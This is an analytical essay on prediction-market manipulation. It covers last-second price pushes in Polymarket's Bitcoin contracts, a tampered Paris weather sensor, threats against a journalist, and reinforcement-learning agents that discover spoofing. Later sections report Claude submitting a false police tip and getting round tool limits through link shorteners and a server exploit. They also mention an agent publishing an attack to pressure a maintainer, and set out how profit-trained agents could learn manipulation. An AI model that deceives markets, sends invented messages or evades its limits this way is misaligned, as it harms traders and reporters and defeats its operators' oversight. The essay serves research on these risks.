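In the spring, a side with at least a 90% chance of winning ten seconds before the close lost 34% of the time when the push went against it, compared with 1% in normal rounds. At those prices, a share in the other side costs less than 10 cents and pays $1 if that side wins.

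The gap between 34% and 1% probably overstates the effect of manipulation. Bad news in the last few seconds would also cause heavy selling and a surprise result, and normal rounds contain few bursts of that size. A fairer baseline would be equally large bursts of trading before the contract existed.

### Who won the money

Polymarket's public ledger let the researchers calculate every wallet's gains. They classed a wallet as a manipulator if it had traded in at least five suspect rounds and made at least $2,000 from them overall. Of about 243,000 wallets, 821 qualified. These wallets gained $8.2 million in the suspect rounds and roughly broke even in the rest. Retail traders lost $7.6 million in the suspect rounds, and market makers lost $0.6 million.

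Nobody has matched these wallets to the accounts that traded on Binance, whose data don't identify traders. A fast bot could have seen Bitcoin jump and bought the winning side from slower traders without pushing the price itself. But the 821 wallets built up their positions steadily during each round, and in rounds with an upward push they held about 8,800 more Up than Down contracts by the close. That suggests they were betting before the push. However, the researchers had selected these wallets for winning, so their positions would tend to be on the winning side anyway.

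The size of the retail loss also depends on how wallets are sorted. One trader's gain is another's loss, so removing the biggest winners from a group leaves the rest with a loss. With the 821 wallets counted as retail, the combined group made about $0.6 million in the suspect rounds, at the market makers' expense. In the model's numerical example, by contrast, about 73% of ordinary traders' losses go to the contract's market maker and only 7% to the manipulator as profit.

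The $8.2 million averages $5,096 per suspect round, before Polymarket's fees and the cost of the pushes on Binance. The average push was $1.7 million of Bitcoin. Buying that much and selling it again costs about $340 for every basis point lost on each trade, so a manipulator who placed the whole push would break even if each trade lost about 15 basis points.

### Could it have been hedging?

The push could be an accidental result of hedging. A market maker that has sold Up contracts loses money if Bitcoin rises, and can protect itself by buying Bitcoin. If market makers do this just before the close, their buying may push the price over the strike.

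Dai and colleagues reply that a contract priced above 90 cents barely responds to Bitcoin, so market makers have almost nothing to hedge in the rounds with the most surprising results. They add that market makers' exposure grew steadily during the round, while the Bitcoin buying came in one burst at the end. They also note that the market makers had sold only about 1,350 more Up contracts than they had bought, which could cost them at most about $1,400. That seems far too little to justify buying $1.7 million of Bitcoin.

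The argument from size is weaker than it looks, because a contract about to settle can be very sensitive to Bitcoin's price. From May to early August, Bitcoin's moves in the final ten seconds had a standard deviation of 2.1 basis points. If these moves follow a bell curve, a 50-cent contract with ten seconds left gains about 19 cents for each basis point that Bitcoin rises. A holder of 1,350 contracts would gain $256 per basis point, and would need about $2.6 million of Bitcoin to offset that exposure. A textbook hedge would therefore be as large as the push. A contract at 90 cents has 44% of this sensitivity, but one at 99 cents has 7%.

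Hedging explains the timing less well. By the same formula, a market maker hedging a close round would have bought several hundred thousand dollars of Bitcoin by second 215 of the 300-second round, but net buying on Binance was still around zero then. A market maker who waited until the end would pay a lot in trading costs for little protection, and would also push Bitcoin towards the result that loses them money. Hedging may account for some of the late trading, but probably not most of it.

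### Settling on an average

The paper's first version appeared on June 30, 2026, and in July Unchained reported that traders may have taken $8.2 million out of the market. Polymarket announced a new settlement rule on July 30. It settled the five-minute contract on a 30-second average price from August 7 and on a 60-second average from August 14. Under the rules of an August contract, as copied by Orrery, the resolution source is Chainlink's 60-second Bitcoin average.

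Averaging makes a late push much less effective. If someone raises Bitcoin by 12 basis points for the last ten seconds, a single closing price rises by 12 basis points, but a 60-second average rises by only two. They would have to hold the price up for the whole minute to raise the average by 12.

Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before August 7 with the 79 days from August 14. The jump in late order flow, measured against the 2025 baseline, fell from 30% to 13%, and the extra price movement disappeared. As the table shows, pushes for the underdog no longer helped it win. In close rounds, the underdog won less often than usual, for unclear reasons. Some trading moved to earlier in the final minute, but it wasn't concentrated in near-even rounds, so manipulators don't seem to have spread their pushes over the longer period.

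They also applied their wallet rule to the 79 days before the switch, which picked out 921 wallets that had made $7.4 million in suspect rounds. In the 79 days after the switch, the same wallets made $8,000. Only 323 were still trading, though in about 1,850 rounds each.

### How much of the drop was luck running out?

Some of this fall would have happened without any change in the rules. The researchers chose the 921 wallets for their gains over the same 79 days they used as the "before" period. Some of those wallets had probably been lucky, and lucky traders tend to do worse afterwards. The spring wallets' break-even record in normal rounds doesn't rule this out, because traders selected for luck in one set of rounds should do no better than average in another.

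The paper doesn't report a test on held-out data, which could have followed the 821 wallets from the spring into May, June and July, when the old rule still applied. If those wallets had kept winning in suspect rounds and stopped only after the switch, luck would be a poor explanation. The paper does follow the 921 wallets on later days, but only after the rule had changed, so that comparison alone can't separate the effect of the new rule from the end of a run of good luck.

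Another of its results gives a rough idea of how much selection matters. For the period after the switch, the researchers relabelled the top tenth of rounds by net flow over the whole final minute as suspect, then applied the same wallet rule. It picked out 184 wallets with gains of $1.1 million, in about as many suspect rounds as before the switch. These wallets had no special advantage in the suspect rounds, so they were probably a mixture of lucky and generally successful traders. Trading volume per round was nearly 60% higher before the switch, so selecting winners in that period might have produced closer to $2 million, still far below $7.4 million.

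In the relabelled rounds, underdogs priced below 10 cents won 8.8% of the time when the flow favoured them, compared with 1.8% in normal rounds. Dai and colleagues say this doesn't by itself show manipulation, because large flows accompany news. The same caution applies to the 34% from the spring.

Another reason for caution is that 6.2% of rounds were still suspect after the switch, compared with 10.3% before it, using the same cut-off. If the later bursts were ordinary trading, more than half of the earlier ones may have been too.

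The best evidence that averaging worked is that, across all rounds, late order flow fell and stopped causing extra price movement. This evidence doesn't depend on which wallets are selected. The extra late flow in near-even rounds also disappeared, but the researchers identified those rounds 60 seconds before the close instead of ten, which makes a late burst harder to detect. Publicity may also have driven some manipulators away, since Bloomberg had covered the study three weeks before the switch.

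The new rule would have hurt honest bots too. In *"TWAP Fixes Latency" Is a Half-Truth That Will Cost Bot Traders Money*, a newsletter post for people who build trading bots, casatrick says the rule "kills last-tick sniping", meaning last-moment bets by traders with faster price data. The share of Polymarket volume in the final ten seconds fell from 6.7% to 1.0%. If some of the 921 wallets belonged to honest bots making such bets, their profits would have collapsed as well.

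### Why fifteen-minute contracts show less of it

Polymarket had offered a fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract, settled on the same feed, since October 2025. In the four months before the five-minute contract launched, order flow just before the fifteen-minute closes rose by only about 7%. The fifteen-minute contract had no detectable effect on the size of price moves, and no reversal was attributable to it.

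In the model, more trading before the close usually moves Bitcoin's price too far from the strike for one push to change the result. With the example's numbers, a push can change the result half the time after one ordinary order, but only about 7% of the time after 20.

This explains why chances to manipulate should be rarer in a longer contract, but not why manipulators would ignore the chances that remain. They should have as much incentive to manipulate a near-even fifteen-minute round as a near-even five-minute one. Yet in the 229 near-even fifteen-minute rounds that Dai and colleagues examined, the late increase in order flow was only about 27% larger than in other rounds, and the price reversed no more than usual. Traders may not have worked out the scheme by then, or may have found the opportunities too rare to pursue.

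### What a learning agent would need

Nothing shows that any of these wallets used a language model. The strategy needs only a short script and an accurate clock, because the settlement time is known in advance.

An agent trained on profit could learn to move Bitcoin's price to win its Polymarket bets without any concept of manipulation. Suppose an agent can trade on both Polymarket and Binance, and its reward is the change in its accounts' total value. While trying out different actions, it sometimes holds 10,000 Up contracts in a near-even round and buys Bitcoin just before the close. If the purchase raises Up's chance of winning from 50% to 65%, the contracts pay $1,500 more on average. If buying and reselling the Bitcoin costs $600, the agent gains an average of $900 a round, and training makes it more likely to make both trades together again.

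Luck would hide this gain at first, because each round's result typically differs from the average by about $5,000. The agent would need about 250 rounds with the late purchase and 250 without it before the difference between the two averages reached twice its standard error. About 17 near-even rounds occur each day, so this would take roughly a month, whereas presidential elections are too rare for an agent to ever collect that many results.

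The agent would also need enough money to move Bitcoin's price, and it would have to time its orders to the second. It would have to learn the scheme through live trading or in a simulator that lets its orders change Bitcoin's price. A language model might skip most of the trial and error by reading a published account of the scheme and writing the script. But the models in Prediction Arena couldn't have carried out the scheme, because they could trade only event contracts.

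An owner could encourage the strategy by accident. If the agent can trade on Binance but its reward counts only the Polymarket account, the $600 cost doesn't affect the reward. The agent would learn to push the price even when the cost is greater than the gain.

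## Tampering with the source that settles a bet

The suspected manipulators of the Bitcoin contract moved Bitcoin's real price. Resolution manipulation instead changes only what the resolution source reports. In spring 2026, people apparently tried to change a thermometer reading at a Paris airport and a journalist's report of a missile strike. Nothing suggests that a language model took part in either attempt.

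### The Paris thermometer

Polymarket lists daily contracts on the highest temperature in Paris. Traders bet for or against readings such as 18°C or 22°C. Until mid-April 2026, Polymarket settled these contracts using the weather station that Météo-France, the national forecasting agency, runs at Charles de Gaulle airport.

On April 6, the temperature there averaged about 18°C all afternoon. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that it rose suddenly to 22°C at around 7 p.m. and then fell back. One Polymarket user won $14,000 by betting on 22°C. On April 15, the reading reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and fell to 16.9°C, then jumped to 21.9°C in 12 minutes as the humidity plunged. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) puts the combined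 bets on the two days at about $1.4 million. Each day's total was more than double the usual, though some of the extra trading may have come after the spikes, as people argued over the result.

A trader called xX25Xx staked $119 on the second day and made $21,398. Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) adds that the stake was 20 times the trader's typical bet and that the trader later deleted the account. The figures imply that the trader bought about 21,500 contracts at roughly half a cent each, so other traders thought the bet had almost no chance.

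Accounts of the bet differ. Insurance Journal describes a winning bet of that size that the day's high would not be 18°C, while Kennedy and colleagues describe a bet that it would be exactly 22°C. A bettor would only have needed to push the reading past 18°C to win the first bet, but would also have needed to stop before 23°C to win the second.

The contract was vulnerable because it depended on the highest reading from a single sensor. A few minutes of warm air can set a new daily maximum, and no later reading can undo it. If the sensor had read 5°C too high for the full 12 minutes, the 24-hour average would have risen by only about 0.04°C. The median of three stations would have stayed between the readings of the two untouched stations. By evening, the day's high also seemed settled, so bets on any other outcome cost almost nothing.

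Weather enthusiasts and Polymarket traders noticed both spikes, and the firm Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area had recorded the one on April 15. The meteorologist Ruben Hallali reported the data to Météo-France. His company watches the station because it certifies insurance policies that pay out when the weather meets set conditions. Pilots and air traffic controllers also use the station's readings, so a false one can be dangerous.

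Météo-France inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police about tampering with an automated data system. It told DL News that it based the complaint on sensor data and physical findings about one of its instruments. People on weather forums suggested that someone had used a hairdryer or a lighter, but nobody had confirmed the method by late April. The investigation was still open then, the press had named no suspect, and nobody had shown that the winning traders had tampered with the sensor.

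On April 19, Polymarket switched to a sensor at Le Bourget, another Paris airport. This replaced the suspect instrument, but the bets still depended on a single thermometer. In July, France's gambling regulator, the ANJ, ordered internet providers to block Polymarket's website. But the ANJ's *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026) gives the promotion of illegal gambling as the reason, and the regulator had been looking into Polymarket since November 2024.

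In the 1920s, gamblers in St. Louis and other US cities offered government weather officials bribes of up to $1,000 to falsify temperature records, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Gil (2026) reports in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* that Kalshi will use The Weather Company's data to verify some of its weather contracts, and describes weather markets as much harder to trade on with inside information. Inside information about the weather itself may be hard to get, but someone could still tamper with the instruments. How much the new data help will depend on whether a contract is still settled by one station's reading.

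### The missile report

On March 10, 2026, Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground outside Beit Shemesh and injured nobody. *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (Fabian, 2026) describes how people who wanted the report changed then sent messages for days.

They had bet on a Polymarket contract that paid Yes if Iran carried out a drone, missile or air strike on Israeli soil that day. Under its rules, intercepted missiles "will not be sufficient for a 'Yes' resolution", even if they landed in Israel and caused damage. The contract would also resolve to No if nobody could confirm a strike within 48 hours, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026). The bets therefore depended on whether an explosion in a forest came from a warhead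 or from the debris of an intercepted missile. Fabian had reported a missile, but the Israeli military's daily summary mentioned no strike.

The contract was vulnerable because it relied on a detail that hardly anyone else had a reason to check. Fabian was confident it was a warhead because of the size of the explosion and because the military had told him so. But he said he wouldn't normally follow up on such a minor blast.

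The first emails politely asked for a correction. Then someone forged a screenshot in which Fabian appeared to agree that the missile had been intercepted, and other people wrote to ask whether it was real. A journalist at another outlet passed on a similar request from an acquaintance, who admitted betting on Polymarket and offered the journalist a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian. Finally, a man calling himself Haim sent death threats with details about Fabian's family and said the report would cost him and others $900,000.

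Fabian considered giving in, since the detail didn't seem to matter, but he expected that the bettors would then demand more. He left the report unchanged and went to the police, who opened an investigation. Polymarket banned the accounts involved and promised to pass their details to the authorities. On March 16 the contract was still open, with Yes the strong favourite. Both published accounts of the case appeared before the contract settled.

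Traders bet most of the money after the explosion. About $200,000 was at stake at the end of March 10, and traders bet another $7 million while they argued over the result. Fabian gives a total of more than $14 million, which may be a different measure of trading. By March 16, two accounts stood to win $1.6 million and $1.3 million on Yes, and two others about $400,000 each on No. The dispute therefore created much of the motive to pressure Fabian. If Polymarket had stopped trading at midnight on March 10, the stakes would have stayed near $200,000, but nobody could have sold a position before settlement.

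### When token holders decide

The people who joined the missile market late were in effect betting on how holders of the UMA token would vote. These holders settle Polymarket's disputes and earn rewards for voting. DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* says that no single organisation decides the outcome under this system, "at least in theory". In practice, Polymarket can influence the vote by clarifying a contract's rules after people have bet.

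On April 30, 2026, The New York Times reported that a New York court was holding under seal a possible suicide note attributed to Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender who died in jail in 2019. Five hours later, Polymarket opened a contract on whether the note would be public by May 8. Under the rules, the note had to be "credibly reported to have been written by Jeffrey Epstein" and intended as a suicide note or final message. A judge released the note on May 6.

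The token holders first voted overwhelmingly for Yes, according to *Polymarket Isn't a Prediction Market for the Real World* (reticulating, 2026). Polymarket then posted a clarification noting that the news articles cited as proof had not "directly authenticated" the note. No won the second vote on May 12. Several voters gave the clarification as their reason.

The blogger, who had bet on the losing side, accuses Polymarket of changing the rules to get the result it wanted. The original wording was less clear than the accusation suggests. The Times had called the note "purportedly" Epstein's, and although experts told the Associated Press that its handwriting matched an earlier note, a careful voter could have doubted from the start that the rule had been met. But bettors had no warning that "credibly reported" might require authentication, and the note hadn't changed between the two votes.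 The same post describes a contract on whether Donald Trump would say "Iran" at events with Xi Jinping. Trump did say it, and early votes favoured Yes until Polymarket added a clarification that footage not broadcast live wouldn't count. The blogger links to livestreams of the remark.

An agent that read the news correctly on May 6 and bought Yes at, say, 95 cents would have lost its whole stake. A trader who wants to influence such a contract could target the evidence, the clarification or the vote. Voters with bets of their own also stand to gain or lose a lot, because Polymarket doesn't use the fractional payout that Freeman and colleagues proposed.

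### Kalshi's staff and its Claude-based assistant

Kalshi decides outcomes itself. According to DeFi Rate, the Massachusetts attorney general has complained that Kalshi "writes the rules for the contract, determines the basis for settlement" and does so without an independent intermediary. The law firm Steptoe describes an ambiguous contract that Kalshi settled under a clause that gives it discretion. Kalshi split the money, so $20 worth of No contracts paid $14.80. A trader who had backed Yes complained to the CFTC and asked for about $3,700, but the regulator distanced itself from the dispute, noting that exchanges operate under their own rulebooks.

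Kalshi also has an internal AI agent called Harrison, built on Anthropic's Claude. The Paypers, citing Bloomberg, reports that Kalshi uses it to test the wording of contracts, which the founders once recruited debate graduates from Yale to do. Co-founder Luana Lopes Lara said that staff across the 150-person company use Harrison, and that the markets team is its heaviest user outside engineering. PYMNTS's *Kalshi Creates AI Agent to Smooth Prediction Market Contracts* describes its purpose similarly. Neither article describes Harrison deciding who wins a bet. DeFi Rate reports that Kalshi has been hiring people to work on automated settlement of sports contracts, but that doesn't mean that Harrison, or any language model, will settle them.

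Testing the wording could prevent some disputes. A model used to look for holes in the Epstein contract might well have found the case in which newspapers published the note but wouldn't vouch for it. Using a model to settle contracts would carry a different risk, because traders would know that some text online could change its decision, and they could try to supply it. Human judges can be misled too, but a journalist or an official who receives a strange request can ask who is behind it, as Fabian eventually did.

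### False news on the contract's own page

Polymarket already publishes AI-written text beside its contracts, in a feature called Market Context that shows a timeline of news and explains how each event moved the price. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University downloaded more than 65,000 entries from 152 markets, each with at least $1 million at stake. Columbia Journalism Review's *Polymarket's AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* (2026) reports that the entries included 353 links to Associated Press stories that the agency confirmed didn't exist.

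One entry falsely said that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had announced a run for president in 2028. A later entry blamed a fundraising shortfall for a 40% fall in her price, again with a link to a nonexistent Associated Press story. In another market, an entry claimed that the Financial Times had reported a deal between the United States and Iran. The link led to a site in a pro-Russian network, and the real Financial Times article had said only that the two sides were "edging closer".

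About half a percent of the entries contain false links. That figure doesn't include the other errors the Tow Center found, which were real stories with the wrong source or the wrong facts. The errors were concentrated in election markets. Polymarket labels the timelines as experimental and tells users that the timelines aren't used to settle bets, so a false entry shouldn't change who gets paid.

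A false timeline entry could still change what people and agents are willing to pay for a contract. A trading agent that reads a contract's page for the rules may also take in the timeline, where an Associated Press logo could make an invented event look like strong evidence. If someone pushes up the price in a thin market and the timeline attributes the rise to an event that never happened, an agent may count the price and the explanation as separate pieces of evidence, although the explanation came from the price move. Nobody has documented an agent losing money this way. An owner can reduce the risk by giving the agent only the contract's rules, without the rest of the page, and by using ordinary code to check that cited articles exist.

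### What a language model could add

A conventional trading bot can influence a contract only by sending orders to an exchange, unless its programmer has written code to do something else. A language-model agent with general internet access could write to a reporter, post on social media, edit a public page or file a report with an official body, even if nobody had planned for it. Such an agent couldn't have warmed the Paris sensor without help from a person or a machine on site. But most of the pressure on Fabian came as text: emails under several names, a forged reply, messages to his colleagues and threats in two languages.

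Language models make such messages cheap to write. Suppose an agent holds 10,000 No contracts and a message to a reporter raises the chance of No by a tenth of a percentage point. The message is worth $10 on average and may cost less than a cent. A person might not bother with an attempt that fails 999 times in a thousand, but an agent would have a reason to send the message and similar ones about every contract it holds.

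Training would do little to reinforce tampering that succeeds so rarely, but a language model has already learned about corrections, complaints and publicity campaigns from its training text. It could also read a contract's rules to find out which source settles it.

Some of these messages would be useful, because a trader who pointed out a reporter's mistake with good evidence would make the source more accurate. The first email to Fabian looked like a request of that kind. Rewarding an agent for profit can't teach it to prefer an honest correction to an invented one, so its owner would need another check, such as a person who approves every outgoing message or a rule that the trading agent can't send any.

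More people can now run trading agents on event contracts. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*, describes a service, announced in September, that lets customers of the investing app Public use AI agents to trade on real-world events. An agent that can only place orders through a broker can't write to anyone, so the risk of tampering is greater if a customer also gives it an email account or a web browser.

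### A false tip to the police

A language model has already sent false information to an official website, though not to win a bet. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was running an automated test in which it invented and carried out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page concerned an unsolved killing in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. The model filled in the form, writing "I may have information regarding this case" and claiming to recall someone who matched the description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out, based on Anthropic's account, that the site gave no description of a perpetrator.

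The model's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records, and nobody forwarded it to detectives. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Philadelphia police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it.

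The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal real-world impact. It attributes most of them to "persistence", meaning Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't complete a task as given. The company has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations while it checks its monitoring.

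Claude had no position in any market and gained nothing from the tip, so none of this is evidence of a profit motive. The incident shows that a model with web access can submit an invented witness statement to an official system, and that its developer may take months to notice. It also shows that an ordinary spam filter can stop such a statement from having any effect. A resolution source with a similar filter would be harder to mislead, but a filter that catches one vague tip may miss a more careful one.

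The cases of persistence bear more directly on trading agents. The limits on tools in Prediction Arena would have stopped its models from writing to a reporter. Claude's use of link shorteners suggests that developers need to test such limits, because the model may not keep to their purpose. An agent that treats a losing position as an unfinished task might look for a way around the limits.

A model can also put pressure on a named person. In another post on its alignment blog, Anthropic (2026) discusses a real case in which an autonomous agent published an attack on a software maintainer to get a decision reversed. This case is closer than the police tip to what happened to Fabian, although again no bet was involved. Anthropic also warns against reading the post's test results as rates of real misbehaviour, because its researchers searched for scenarios that would make models fail.

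### Has a trading agent tried it?

None of these reports describes a language-model agent that traded on an event and then tried to influence the result or the resolution source. The people known to have pressured Fabian included a bettor one of his colleagues knew personally and a caller posing as a lawyer. The suspected tampering in Paris involved a physical instrument.

The absence of a reported case is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Polymarket's ledger records trades but not emails, and a reporter who receives a polite request for a correction can't easily tell whether a person or a program wrote it, or whether the sender has a bet. Fabian made the connection because some of the people who questioned him had X profiles that showed an interest in Polymarket. An agent writing from a new account would leave no such clue, and only its operator's logs would link the message to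 the bet.

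## Learning agents that discover spoofing

Spoofing means placing orders with the intent to cancel them, in order to mislead other traders about supply and demand. It requires only an exchange account, unlike tampering with a thermometer or threatening a journalist. In a simulated stock market, a small program trained only to make money discovered the tactic by itself.

Suppose a trader wants to sell 500 Yes contracts. The best bid is 39 cents and the best ask is 41, with 1,000 contracts at each price. The trader posts a decoy bid for 4,000 more contracts at 39 cents, hoping that nobody accepts it. Bots that treat this as strong demand raise their own bids to 41 cents. The trader sells them the 500 contracts for $10 more than they would have brought at 39 cents, then cancels the decoy. If other traders had accepted the whole decoy bid, the trader would have had to buy 4,000 unwanted contracts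 for $1,560.

### A spoofer, a recogniser and a learner

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to favour the actions that lead to the most reward. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) gave such an agent up to seven yes-or-no facts, such as whether it held stock and whether it had unfilled orders. It had six possible actions: buy immediately, post a bid slightly below the market, replace that bid with a fresh one, cancel its orders, sell everything, or do nothing. Its reward was the gain or loss on each sale, minus a small cost for every message to the exchange. The agent learned an estimate of the long-run reward for each action in each situation, at most 768 numbers in all.

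The agent traded in ABIDES, an open-source market simulator, alongside 1,000 ordinary traders who had their own valuations of the stock. Ten fast traders also took part, predicting price moves from the balance of buy and sell orders in the book.

Byrd first wrote a spoofing program by hand and used its orders to train a recogniser, a neural network that scores 20 consecutive orders and cancellations from 0 to 1 by how closely they resemble spoofing. In testing, it missed one of about 17,000 spoofing sequences and wrongly flagged 36 sequences that weren't spoofing. The test was fairly easy, because the recogniser only had to distinguish a scripted spoofer from other scripted traders.

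The learning agent then replaced the script. It trained for ten simulated market days, and Byrd measured its behaviour over the next ten. The table gives average daily profits. The last column leaves out the fastest of the ten fast traders, which Byrd reports separately.

| Agent | Recogniser's score | Agent's profit | Profit of each fast trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest script | 0.000 | $517 | −$1,654 |
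| Spoofing script | 0.842 | $48,627 | −$158,853 |
| Learner that can't post bids or cancel | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| Learner with all six actions | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| Same learner, adjusted reward | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
| Same learner, adjusted choices | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

With all six actions, the learner made far more than the honest script, and its orders looked like spoofing. Its profit ranged from $23,644 to $120,997 a day, depending on the size of its bids. It also occasionally lost very large amounts, which Byrd thinks happened when other traders accidentally filled its decoys.

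The agent kept less than 1% of the money that the fast traders lost. The rest went to the ordinary traders, who happened to be on the other side of the fast traders' mistaken trades. An agent rewarded only for its own profit has no reason to avoid causing losses more than 100 times as large as its gain.

### Did the guided agents stop spoofing?

Byrd used the recogniser to discourage spoofing in two ways. In one version of the agent, Byrd multiplied the reward for each profitable sale by one minus the recogniser's score, so a $1,000 gain with a score of 0.755 counted as only $245. In the other version, the agent checked how each possible action would change the score, and multiplied the action's estimated value by one minus that score before choosing. The second method is flawed because it moves negative estimates closer to zero, so a losing action can become more attractive the more it looks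 like spoofing.

The fast traders' losses cast doubt on Byrd's conclusion that both agents stayed profitable without learning to spoof. Each fast trader still lost about $85,000 a day, compared with less than $2,000 when the learner couldn't post or cancel bids. The guided agents also made about 40 times as much as the honest script. They may well have been misleading the fast traders in ways that the recogniser hadn't learned to detect. Byrd acknowledges that this kind of guidance can inhibit only behaviour that the recogniser detects.

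### How much did the setup help?

None of the agent's six actions was labelled as spoofing, but together they made spoofing easy to discover. Before training the agent, Byrd checked that a script using the same actions could spoof profitably. The "replace" action let the agent keep a large bid near the market in a single step. The agent was also more than 600 times as fast as the quickest of the ten fast traders, and those traders never learned to distrust its bids.

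The learner that couldn't post or cancel bids had no way to spoof, so its clean record is weak evidence about its preferences. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) summarises the result as a trader that could discover spoofing "so long as it could place and cancel limit orders". Any market maker on Kalshi or Polymarket needs to do both, so it was realistic to give the agent those actions. The reliable victims and the speed advantage probably helped the agent more than a real market would.

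### Market conditions that favour spoofing

In *Learning Unfair Trading*, Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015) asked when spoofing is the best policy. In their model, a trader moves around a small grid by buying and selling contracts, trying to reach a portfolio growth target. A blocked square represents a contract that is hard to trade, and a spoofing move can shift the block. From one square, the trader reaches the target in two steps by spoofing and in four by trading honestly.

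When the researchers raised the cost of every spoofing move from 1 to 4.53, honest trading became the best policy everywhere, but this penalty applied every time. If regulators caught only one spoofing move in a hundred, the fine would have to be 353 times the cost of an ordinary move to have the same average effect. Making spoofing unreliable was less effective. Even when a spoofing move shifted the block only 10% of the time, spoofing was still among the best moves in some squares, though mostly in the same direction as an honest trade.

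The model built by Martínez-Miranda and colleagues can't show that an agent would discover spoofing, because they included the spoofing moves in it, chose a grid on which manipulation could be the best policy, and calculated that policy from complete knowledge of the rules.

Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, let a market maker place only ordinary orders and worked out when its most rewarding sequence of orders would amount to spoofing. In their Nasdaq data from April 2023, market orders to buy Apple shares arrived almost nine times as often when the order book leaned towards buyers as when it leaned towards sellers. For every stock they examined, spoofing was the best policy for market makers within some range of risk tolerance. This result assumes that a decoy order attracts buyers as effectively as genuine demand does, which these data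 can't establish.

In *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) simulated markets in which they varied the price gaps a market maker left between its bids and asks, and between successive orders on each side. Spoofing was much less profitable in the liquid markets, where the gaps were smaller, and the spoofers there ended up behaving more like ordinary traders.

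### What newer experiments add

In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026), Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo trained an agent that chose only how much to buy or sell in each of 21 steps. After 500 practice runs, it bought for 20 steps and sold everything in the last. This pump-and-dump used real trades, so it is price manipulation but not spoofing.

The strategy can profit because the simulated price responds weakly to large orders. Buying 20 units one at a time raises the price 20 times as much as buying one unit, but selling all 20 at once lowers it by only about 1.35 times the effect of that single purchase. Much of the pattern also came from the setup, because the reward, as the paper defines it, favours buying at each step, and the rules force the agent to sell everything at the end. At the volatility the researchers consider realistic, no method made a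 detectable profit.

In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025), a learning agent traded shares and also chose how positive or negative a small Llama language model's social media posts should be. A second trader bought and sold according to the mood of such posts. The learning agent, rewarded only for portfolio growth, made an average of $803 a day with the posts and $533 without them.

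Byrd concludes that the agent learned to manipulate the other trader. But results varied so much that the difference between setups would be only about 1.4 standard errors if the 180 trials of each were independent. Byrd also tested the agent on the same hour of data it trained on. The language model only wrote the posts, and the learning agent did not understand them.

According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the main change since Byrd's first experiment is that developers now train language models on trading rewards too. But none of the experiments above trained a language model on profit in a market where it could post and cancel decoy orders.

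### Would it work on event contracts?

Nobody appears to have measured spoofing on Kalshi or Polymarket. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Fabre and Challet, 2025) studies how to detect it on crypto exchanges from the size of new orders and their distance from the best price. Completed trades alone can't reveal spoofing, so a similar study of event contracts would also need records of orders, including cancelled ones, which Polymarket's public ledger doesn't contain.

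Thin order books make spoofing easier. Cartea and colleagues measure the tilt of a book as

(bids − asks) / (bids + asks),

counting only the contracts at the best prices. In the opening example, the decoy raises this from zero to 0.67, well above the level of one-third at which they call a book "buy-heavy". With 100,000 contracts on each side, the same decoy would raise it to only 0.02.

Spoofing also works only if other traders react to the order book, and it is unknown how many bots on these exchanges do. Traders with their own forecasts are harder to fool, because someone who thinks the contract is worth 30 cents will see a decoy bid at 39 cents as a good chance to sell.

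The risk of being filled may be the strongest deterrent, because news can suddenly make an event contract worthless. If traders then sell into the whole decoy before the spoofer cancels it, the spoofer loses $1,560, as much as 156 successful spoofs earn at $10 each. The tactic would lose money on average if this happened in more than about 0.6% of attempts. Gu, Wang and colleagues found that spoofers who updated their orders less often ran a greater risk of unwanted fills. A language model that acts every 15 to 45 minutes, as in Prediction Arena, would run a high risk of such fills, though it could write a fast script to manage the orders.

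A spoofer pays the bid-ask spread when they have to accept someone else's offer and earns it when they attract traders to their own standing order, so a wide spread can hurt or help them. In Cartea and colleagues' model, spoofing becomes less attractive as the spread narrows and disappears when the spread is zero.

A fixed end date limits spoofing mainly near settlement, when a trader whose decoy order is filled has little time to sell the contracts. It matters much less when a contract has months to run, since a spoof may take only seconds. Cartea and colleagues found that algorithms can still learn to spoof when trading has a fixed end.

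### Training an agent and prompting a language model

An agent that starts with no knowledge of spoofing can learn it only where other traders react to its orders, which rules out replays of old order books. It can learn spoofing in a live market, or in a simulator if some of the simulated traders are easy to fool. The agent doesn't need to know that it is deceiving anyone, which complicates legal rules based on intent.

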